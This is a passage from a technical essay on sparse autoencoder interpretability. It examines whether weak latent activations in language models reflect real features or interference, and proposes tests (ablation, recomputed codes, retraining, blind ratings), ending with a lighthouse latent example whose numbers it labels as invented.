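The model also had only one layer, so the SAE's input vector fed almost directly into the scores for the next token. Apart from a rescaling step, an activation of 0.5 changed these scores a tenth as much as an activation of 5, and no later layer could filter it out. Bricken and colleagues argue that larger activations should have larger effects in deeper models too, but acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive.

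If a latent's effect is proportional to its activation, it makes sense to weight each firing by its strength. Bricken and colleagues plotted the Arabic latent's activations this way, so that one firing at 6 counted as much as twelve at 0.5. Most of the weighted total came from Arabic text, so the latent's many weak firings on other text account for only a small part of its output.

Weighting by size doesn't always make weak activations negligible. The first-position latent that Gao and colleagues found fires at about 14.7 on the first token of each 64-token sequence. It also fires much more weakly on roughly 28% of all tokens, all in later positions. If those weak activations averaged 0.5, they would supply 38% of the latent's total activation, and if they averaged 1, they would supply 55%.

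The result also depends on assuming that effects are proportional to activations. If effects grew with the square of the activation, each activation would need to be weighted by its square. Weak activations of 0.5 would then make up 2% of the first-position latent's total instead of 38%.

### The cost of rounding to zero

Deleting weak activations is another way to test whether they matter. Templeton and colleagues report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity among weak activations without substantially increasing the reconstruction error. They mention this in passing, without figures, as a reason not to worry much about low specificity in that range.

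Deleting weak activations should increase the squared error only slightly, whether or not they carry information. Suppose a token has 20 active latents at a strength of 5 and 200 at 0.3, all with perpendicular decoder directions and correct values. The strong latents account for $20 \times 5^2 = 500$ of the vector's squared length and the weak ones for $200 \times 0.3^2 = 18$. Deleting every weak activation would increase the squared error by less than 4% of the squared length. That could easily seem insubstantial for an SAE like those of Templeton and colleagues, which explain at least 65% of the variance and so leave up to 35% unexplained.

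Reconstruction error also treats all directions alike, while the model may be much more sensitive to some than to others. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that, for this reason, ordinary training biases SAEs towards neglecting features that have small activation values but strongly influence the output. Their criticism is about what an SAE learns, but it applies equally to deciding which activations to delete.

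The model's own loss would better measure how much removing weak activations harms its performance. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. Recalculating this figure with all weak activations set to zero would show how much of it depends on them.

### Activation plateaus

In a deeper model, later layers could suppress weak activations before they reach the output. Theories of computation in superposition suggest that a network needs this kind of error correction, because interference would otherwise build up from layer to layer.

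In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took an activation vector from early in GPT-2 small, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector with realistic statistics instead, the output began to change immediately. The region around a real vector where the output barely changes is called an activation plateau.

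A rotation of 40° moves the end of the vector by 68% of the vector's length, but this change is spread over 768 dimensions. If the vector had a length of 40 and the change were spread evenly, the change along a typical direction would be about $40 \sin 40^\circ / \sqrt{768} = 0.93$. The experiment therefore resembles many small leaks occurring at once, and the model seems to suppress most of their effect.

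A mechanism that suppresses small values would explain how a model can tolerate interference, but it wouldn't mean that weak activations are interference. Later layers receive only the activation vector, so if interference and mild anger add the same small amount of the anger direction, those layers can distinguish them only by using other features. The mechanism could suppress both, and the activation for mild anger would then be accurate but have no effect on the output.

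The amount of suppression seems to depend on the layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, gradually changed GPT-2 Large's activation vector from its value on one text to its value on another that differed only in the last token. The plateaus became flatter as the change passed through more layers, though some pairs of texts showed no plateau. Holding the outputs of the feedforward layers constant removed the plateaus, but doing the same for attention did not. A weak activation near the end of a model may therefore have more effect than an equal one near the beginning, because fewer layers remain to suppress it.

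Training appears to create the plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found no plateaus in randomly initialised models. In trained models, the plateaus' boundaries were sharper after more training and in larger models.

Plateaus may not be a sign of error correction, and they may not apply to single latents. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that GPT-2 may simply behave strangely on vectors unlike those it normally produces. They also reported that the output was more sensitive to changes towards other real vectors than to random changes, but Heimersheim later doubted this result because the choice of baseline might explain it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found that vectors assembled from SAE latents lack the plateaus that surround real vectors.

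A newer paper, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), supports some kind of correction in larger models, based on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Synthetic vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones tended to shrink as they passed through a block of layers, while real ones grew. Over successive layers, the synthetic vectors came to behave like real ones. If later layers can correct synthetic vectors, they may also repair some of the damage from an ablation, and the ablation would then underestimate how much the model used the activation.

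These experiments don't show whether the model treats the directions of latents differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by comparing changes along one direction with changes along a mixture of two. They measured how far they had to rotate a vector at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B before the second-to-last layer responded strongly. They then fitted the results with a formula in which the response to a change $v$ depends on

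$$\sum_i c_i\,|v_i|^p ,$$

where $v_i$ is the size of the change along direction $i$ and $c_i$ is the model's sensitivity to that direction. If $p = 2$, a mixture of two equally sensitive, perpendicular directions has the same effect as an equally large change along either one. If $p$ is greater than 2, the mixture has less effect, as one would expect from a mechanism that preserves features and suppresses everything else.

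For the decoder directions of the 33 most active latents, $p$ averaged 2.28, compared with 2.03 for random directions. It was 2.42 for directions built from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The difference from random directions seems real, and for the contrastive directions it also appeared in five other models, but it is small in practice. An even mixture of $n$ directions must be $n^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a change along one of them to have the same effect. With $p = 2.28$, a mixture of two directions must be only 4% larger. If the formula held for 100 directions, a mixture of 100 would have to be 33% larger.

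Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect a higher exponent for the model's true features, because latents only approximate them. In a toy network with known features, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4. They also say plateaus might reflect general robustness rather than error correction. Either way, the evidence about weak activations is indirect, because the rotations were large enough to leave the plateau.

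### Many weak activations together

Even if no single weak activation has a measurable effect, many of them together might. Suppose a neuron in a later layer fires when its input exceeds 1, and 40 latents each contribute a tenth of their activation to that input. If all 40 latents have an activation of 0.3, the input is 1.2 and the neuron fires. Ablating any one latent lowers the input only to 1.17, so the neuron still fires, and ablating the latents one at a time would show no effect on it. Ablating all 40 together would turn it off.

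This requires the weak activations to push in the same direction, as 40 slight hints of sarcasm might. If they were unrelated leaks that raised or lowered the neuron's input at random, together they would typically change it by only about 0.19. The model could therefore use many weak pieces of evidence for one conclusion and still be largely unaffected by noise.

In the formula that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted, many weak activations can also have a considerable joint effect. If their directions are perpendicular and the model is equally sensitive to each, 100 activations of 0.3 have the same effect as a single activation of 3 when $p = 2$, 2.3 when $p = 2.28$, and still 1.4 when $p = 3$. Error correction as strong as that measured so far would weaken this joint effect but not eliminate it.

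Adding up the effects of separate ablations isn't a reliable way to estimate their joint effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides a latent's contribution into a part along the direction in which the activation vectors vary most and a perpendicular remainder. It removes each part separately, then both together, and sums the effects over the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the parts separately raises the loss by a total of 0.73, compared with 0.83 for removing them together. In Pythia 6.9B, the totals are 2.23 and 1.99. Since the effects don't add up even for two parts of one latent, there is little reason to expect them to add up across hundreds of latents.

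In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published experiment to a joint test. They gave Gemma 2 9B Instruct passages with questions that it could answer correctly, and ranked the active latents by their average activation over the text. They then zeroed half as many latents as were active on the last token. The model still gave exactly the right answer 98.4% of the time when they zeroed the least active latents, but only 53.4% of the time when they zeroed the most active ones.

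The result suggests that the model can do without some weak activations, even when they are removed together, but it doesn't test the weak part of each latent's range. A latent that fires once in a long passage has a very low average, even if that activation is strong for the latent. The least active set may therefore have consisted mostly of latents that fired on very few tokens. It was probably also a small share of the latents that fired, since many more fire somewhere in a passage than on its last token. Zeroing the most active latents must have changed the vectors far more than zeroing the least active ones, but the researchers didn't compare either set with control changes of the same size.

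Shu and colleagues also ranked latents by activation multiplied by the gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a small change in the activation. Zeroing the top set from this ranking reduced correct answers to 30.6%, compared with 53.4% when ranking by activation alone. When only the top latent was zeroed, the figures were 80.5% and 94.8%, respectively. A latent's strength therefore doesn't fully predict its influence, and some weaker activations may matter more than stronger ones.

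A direct test would remove all weak activations at once and measure how much the loss increases. On every token, it would zero each latent whose activation falls in the bottom part of that latent's range and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. In the earlier example with 200 activations of 0.3, this moves the vector by $0.3\sqrt{200} \approx 4.2$, almost as far as removing one strong latent. The controls would have to move the vector equally far, for example by subtracting the same amounts along the decoder directions of randomly chosen inactive latents, or by slightly reducing the strong activations.

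Zeroing also removes the average contribution of weak activations, so a further test could be to replace each weak activation with another weak one from the same latent on an unrelated text. This would keep the averages roughly the same but remove their connection to the current text. If the loss rose as much as it did after zeroing, the model would be using information about which latents fire weakly on which tokens. That information could still differ from what the labels describe.

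## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Ablation can show that a model uses a weak activation, but the effect could come from a weaker instance of the labeled concept, a second concept mixed into the latent, or a case the label missed. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run several tests on the same activations. The table shows the result each explanation predicts if the test works as intended.

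| Explanation | Other latents predict the firing | Recomputed code, same dictionary | Another width or sparsity | Blind rating of the text | Ablation of the weak band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Yes | Disappears if the features can be told apart, otherwise stays | Changes if the encoder direction changes | Unrelated, or related if a close neighbour leaks | Usually no more effect than the control |
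| Encoder error | Usually | Disappears | Often returns, since the new encoder has the same limits | Mostly unrelated | No more effect than the control, or lower loss |
| Badly divided dictionary | Yes, if the other concept has a latent | Usually stays | Often disappears or moves to another latent | Unrelated for mixed concepts, related for siblings | More effect than the control |
| Graded membership | Only as far as concepts occur together | Stays, unless it is too small for a sparse code | Usually stays | Related | More effect than the control, unless later layers suppress it |
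| Label too narrow | Only as far as concepts occur together | Stays | Usually stays | Unrelated to the label, but with a pattern of its own | More effect than the control |

If an activation disappears when a better inference method recomputes the latent activations, interference may still have helped cause it. The disappearance shows only that better inference can remove the activation.

### Predicting a firing from the other latents

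The SAE's own output shows how much the other latents contribute to a pre-activation. Leave latent $i$ out of the reconstruction, and let $r_{-i}$ be the part of the activation vector that the others fail to explain. Then

$$z_i = \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) \;+\; w_i \cdot r_{-i} \;+\; (b_i + w_i \cdot c).$$

As a made-up example, suppose the constant in the last bracket is −0.3 and the latent's activation is 0.5. If the other latents contribute 0.7 and the unexplained part 0.1, those leaks from other latents would be enough to make a ReLU latent fire. If the two contributions are swapped, the vector contains something along $w_i$ that no other latent accounts for, which could be the latent's own feature or one that the dictionary lacks.

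Missing features are a serious possibility. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) used a linear function of the activation vector to predict an SAE's error vector. This explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, so the errors contain a lot of structure as well as any noise.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* is the closest published work to this test. It divides a latent's activation into its response to its own decoder direction, leaks from other latents, the bias and the reconstruction error, and averages each part over all the latent's firings. In Pythia 160M SAEs with identical encoder and decoder directions, the average leak closely predicted the learned bias, especially in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. A bias can cancel a latent's average leak but not the variation from token to token, and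 that variation would produce occasional false firings. Restricting the calculation to weak firings would be a small extension, but no published study seems to have tried it.

A regression can go further by estimating how much each latent contributes instead of taking the overlaps as given. It fits the pre-activation $z_i$ to the activations of the other latents. If those latents track their features accurately and the unexplained part is unrelated to them, the coefficient for latent $j$ will be

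$$\beta_j = w_i \cdot u_j + (w_i \cdot d_i)\,s_j ,$$

where $s_j$ is the average increase in the strength of feature $i$ for each unit of $f_j$, with the other latents held constant. Under pure interference $s_j$ is zero, so each coefficient equals an overlap. If the Christmas latent overlaps with "December" by 0.3 but has a coefficient of 0.45, and $w_i \cdot d_i$ is 1, the additional 0.15 comes from the Christmas feature itself being stronger in texts about December.

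The regression should include tokens where the latent stays at zero. Fitting it only to tokens where the latent fires removes most of the variation in $z_i$ and shrinks the coefficients. In the earlier example of random leaks in 4,096 dimensions with a cut-off of 0.5, if the other latents explain half of the variance, this would shrink the coefficients to about an eighth of their correct size. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that interference was slight.

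An unrestricted regression could also fit almost any pattern, because it would have tens of thousands of latents as predictors and only a few hundred weak firings to learn from. A safer first model uses one predictor, the sum of the other latents' activations weighted by their overlaps, and is tested on held-out texts.

Even a successful prediction doesn't show whether the model's features overlap or the SAE has learned a bad direction, as with the earlier recipe latent that leans towards fractions.

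### Recomputing the code

To test the encoder, researchers can keep the dictionary and search for a better sparse code for each vector. The firings that disappear may be due to the amortisation gap. Engels and colleagues ran gradient pursuit on dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with the same number of active latents per token as the original encoder. The unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%.

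Weak activations account for little of the variance, so the search may still have removed many of them. Counting the weak and strong activations that remain would show whether it did, and would need no new training.

An activation can persist after the encoder is replaced and still be inaccurate. In controlled experiments, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced SAE encoders with an iterative method that started either from zero or from the SAE encoder's output. Neither version meaningfully improved recovery of the true features, because the dictionary's directions were wrong.

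The outcome also depends on the search method. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three iterative methods on the same frozen decoders. One of them, which adds latents one at a time, seemed to work better than the other two on vectors that aren't exactly sparse combinations of the dictionary's directions. Researchers also have to decide how small an activation must be to count as having disappeared. In the iterative codes that O'Neill and colleagues computed for GPT-2 small, no value was exactly zero, and they counted about 19 active latents per token by ignoring values below 0.00001. Researchers should therefore fix a minimum activation in advance and check that two methods agree.

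Sparse methods can also discard real but weak activations. To measure how often this happens, one could take vectors from texts on which the latent stays at zero, add a small amount of its decoder direction, and count how often the search recovers it. Suppose the search removes 90% of leaks. If it removes 10% of these planted cases, a leak is nine times as likely to disappear as a real case. If it removes 60% of them, a leak is only 1.5 times as likely to disappear, and the test provides little evidence about any one firing.

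A probabilistic method might distinguish a bad encoder from an ambiguous vector. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* considers binary features with random noise and proves that an encoder with one fixed projection per latent generally can't compute the exact probability that a feature is present. Its alternative, BeFOND, estimates these probabilities through repeated steps in which overlapping latents compete to explain the vector. If BeFOND assigned a probability near zero to a latent that had fired weakly, the encoder would have been at fault, while a probability of 0.3 would suggest that the vector itself is ambiguous. This probability would reflect uncertainty about whether the vector contains a direction, which is different from uncertainty in the model about what the text means. BeFOND also treats latents as on or off, so it is less suited to features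 that vary in intensity.

### Retraining the dictionary

Training a second dictionary with more latents, or with more of them active on each token, tests whether the weak firings depend on how the first dictionary divided the model's concepts. The researcher then has to decide which new latent corresponds to the old one. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) shows that two latents can have identical decoder directions and uncorrelated activations, or the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct every vector perfectly.

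Some latents may have no counterpart in a smaller dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares decoder directions in two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Many latents in the larger dictionary closely resembled one in the smaller, but 657 didn't. On average, the smaller dictionary reconstructed inputs worse when these latents were active, so they seem to represent something the smaller dictionary lacked.

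To study weak firings, it would make sense to match latents by their strong activations alone and then compare their weak activations. Matching on the whole range would favour partners that also agree at the weak end, which would hide some of the disagreement the test is meant to find. The comparison should also use pre-activations, because a higher cut-off in the new latent can be enough to make a firing disappear.

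Retraining changes some firings even at the same width, so the test needs a second dictionary that differs only in its random starting weights. If 30% of the weak firings are missing from that dictionary and 45% are missing from a wider one, only the additional 15 percentage points are evidence about width.

A latent's weak activation on a real but weaker example of its concept can disappear in a wider dictionary if that dictionary splits the concept and another of the resulting latents activates instead. An activation that remains may still come from a flaw that both dictionaries share. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), varying an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't resolve absorption.

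*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that, in image models, latents in larger dictionaries matched human annotations better but tended to respond less reliably when a single attribute of an image changed, so a wider dictionary is not necessarily a better guide.

### Blind ratings with non-firing texts

Raters can judge whether a text has anything to do with a label without knowing whether the latent fired on it, or how strongly. Texts on which it stayed at zero show how often raters see a link that isn't there. If raters call a share $p$ of the weak firings related and a share $q$ of the non-firing texts, an estimate of the share that is really related is

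$$\pi = \frac{p - q}{1 - q}.$$

With $p = 0.40$ and $q = 0.10$, $\pi$ is one third. The formula assumes that raters recognise every real case and that they falsely link unrelated firings to the label as often as they do non-firing texts.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests labels in a way that researchers could adapt to weak activations. For each latent, it uses up to 50 activating texts drawn from all four quartiles of the activation range, and up to 50 random texts on which the latent stays at zero. It adds up to 50 harder texts, on which the latent stays at zero but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. Two language models write labels and test each other's, using texts from different articles than those used to write the labels. The models predict whether the latent fires, so a study of weak activations would have to ask them instead whether the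 text is related to the label, and report the results for each level of activation strength.

The harder cases matter because the sibling and graded-membership explanations both predict that weak firings occur on texts related to the label. If raters find the sibling's texts just as related to the label as the texts with weak firings, the ratings show only that both sets involve related concepts. Separating weak firings where the sibling is strongly active from those where it isn't would help, because graded membership predicts that relatedness still rises with activation strength when the sibling isn't strongly active.

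Ratings also can't show which part of a text caused the latent to fire, but changing one detail would help. If a Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on a passage about Alcatraz and still fires after someone replaces Alcatraz with an inland prison, San Francisco's landmarks probably weren't the cause.

### Combining the ratings with ablation

Ablating the weak activations tests whether they affect the model's loss, which raters can't judge. Each ablation needs a control that moves the vector equally far. In the next table, an effect means that removing the activation raises the loss more than the control does.

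| | Effect on the model | No effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Related text** | A lesser case that the model uses, a sibling's case, or a useful leak from a close neighbour | A real case that later layers suppress or don't need, a leak from a neighbour, or a link that only the rater sees |
| **Unrelated text** | A label that is too narrow or describes the wrong side of the latent, or a second concept mixed into it | A random leak, an encoder error or noise |

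The DNA latent's activation on "5'-" has an effect even though the text looks unrelated to the label, at least to a rater who doesn't know the notation. The same could be true of a latent that predicts words about reputation.

If ablation lowers the loss more than the control does, the activation was harming the predictions. This could happen because interference reaches the model's own computation, or because a reasonable guess happened to be wrong in the sampled texts. Concluding that ablation has no meaningful effect requires an estimate precise enough to rule one out.

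*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) removes different subsets of the most active latents on a prompt while keeping the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the SAE can't reconstruct. The same method would work for weakly active latents. No published study seems to have combined blind ratings with ablation for weak activations.

### Sample sizes and the order of the tests

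Rare latents may not fire often enough for these tests. In the larger of two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues examined, about 30% of latents fired no more than 200 times in ten million tokens. A latent with 200 firings has only 20 in its bottom decile, so collecting 200 weak firings would take about 100 million tokens. Firings from the same document often share a cause, so it is better to take only one from each document.

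The best way to allocate texts depends on whether the question is about one latent or the whole dictionary. For each of 1,000 latents per SAE, Engels and colleagues scored the label on seven texts from each activation decile and 50 texts on which the latent didn't fire. Averaging across latents gives a precise score for each decile, but a single latent's score in one decile has a standard error of up to 19 percentage points because it is based on only seven texts.

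Suppose the share of firings related to a latent's label averages 42% and varies between latents with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 4,000 ratings, sampling 20 firings from each of 200 latents would measure the average to within about 3 points. Sampling 200 firings from each of 20 latents would measure it only to within about 9 points, though it would reveal much more about each latent.

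Ablation may need more firings than the ratings do. If the difference between ablation and control has a standard deviation of 0.025 across firings, 200 firings are enough to estimate the average difference to within 0.0035, but estimating it to within 0.001 would take about 2,400.

Researchers should choose the weak band, the label and the minimum activation before looking at any results. The ratings can then come first, so that the results of the other tests don't influence them. The overlap calculation and the recomputed code can follow, because they need only stored vectors and the existing SAE. Ablation can come next, since it requires further runs of the language model. Retraining usually takes the most compute, so it makes sense to do it last.

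*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) follows a similar order in a particle physics model. It first looks for an association between a latent and a property, then tests the latent's selectivity on new data, and intervenes only on latents that pass, using latents with similar firing rates as controls. For weak activations, however, researchers should also ablate the firings that raters find unrelated to the label, or they would miss any that the model uses.

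### One latent and 200 weak firings

The numbers in this example are invented. A latent labelled "lighthouses" fires strongly on lighthouses. Researchers take 200 firings from its bottom decile, each from a different document, and 200 texts where it doesn't fire. Blind raters judge 84 of the weak firings and 20 of the non-firing texts to be related to lighthouses.

The shares are 42% and 10%, so the formula gives 36% (95% interval: 27% to 44%), or about 71 firings that are really related. The other 13 or so of the 84 links that raters saw are probably accidental.

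The researchers then apply the other tests to the same 200 firings. "Leaks suffice" means the other latents' contributions would have made the latent fire even without the unexplained part of the vector. The last column gives the average increase in loss beyond the control, with a 95% interval.

| Rating and recomputed code | Firings | Leaks suffice | Missing from a wider dictionary | Additional loss from ablation |
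|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related, stays | 70 | 18 | 9 | 0.010 (0.004 to 0.016) |
| Related, disappears | 14 | 10 | 8 | 0.001 (−0.012 to 0.014) |
| Unrelated, stays | 36 | 30 | 29 | 0.010 (0.002 to 0.018) |
| Unrelated, disappears | 80 | 70 | 44 | 0.000 (−0.005 to 0.005) |

The 70 related firings that survive recomputation are mostly on buoys, foghorns and ships' lights. Ablating them makes the model's predictions worse, which fits either graded membership or a label that should have been "lighthouses and other aids to navigation". Checking whether the latent fires more strongly on clearer cases would help distinguish the two. Leaks alone, perhaps from a latent for harbours, would have been enough to cause 18 of the firings, so some of these may be siblings' cases or useful leaks from a neighbour.

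Most of the 36 unrelated firings that survive are on goalkeepers, shopkeepers and bookkeepers. "Lighthouse keeper" is a common phrase, so the lighthouse latent has learned a direction that partly represents "keeper". In the wider dictionary, which has a better latent for that word, 29 of the firings disappear. The original dictionary also has a "keeper" latent, which predicts many of the firings but reconstructs the word too poorly to replace the lighthouse latent when the search recomputes the code. Ablation has an effect because the vector contains "keeper", so the effect isn't evidence that the model weakly represents a lighthouse when it processes a football report.

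The 80 unrelated firings that disappear have no common subject. Leakage from other latents is enough to explain 70 of them, and a better code removes all 80. Those 70 probably began as interference and survived because the encoder didn't subtract it, so both explanations apply to them. The other ten could come from missing features or noise. The retraining result is harder to interpret, because 44 of the 80 are missing from the wider dictionary, but even more, 50, are missing from a second dictionary of the original width.

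The tests don't show which explanation accounts for the 14 related firings that disappear. Some of these firings were probably related to the label only by chance, and the search also lost 10% of the weak activations that the researchers had planted. The ablation interval is too wide to distinguish between the explanations.

The largest group, the unrelated firings that disappear, makes up 40% of the sample (interval 33% to 47%). If the researchers had only ablated all 200 firings, they would have found that the loss rose by 0.005 on average (interval 0.002 to 0.009). They could have concluded that the model uses this latent's weak activations, but they would not have learned that almost all of the effect came from 106 of them, or that about a third of those 106 were about keepers.
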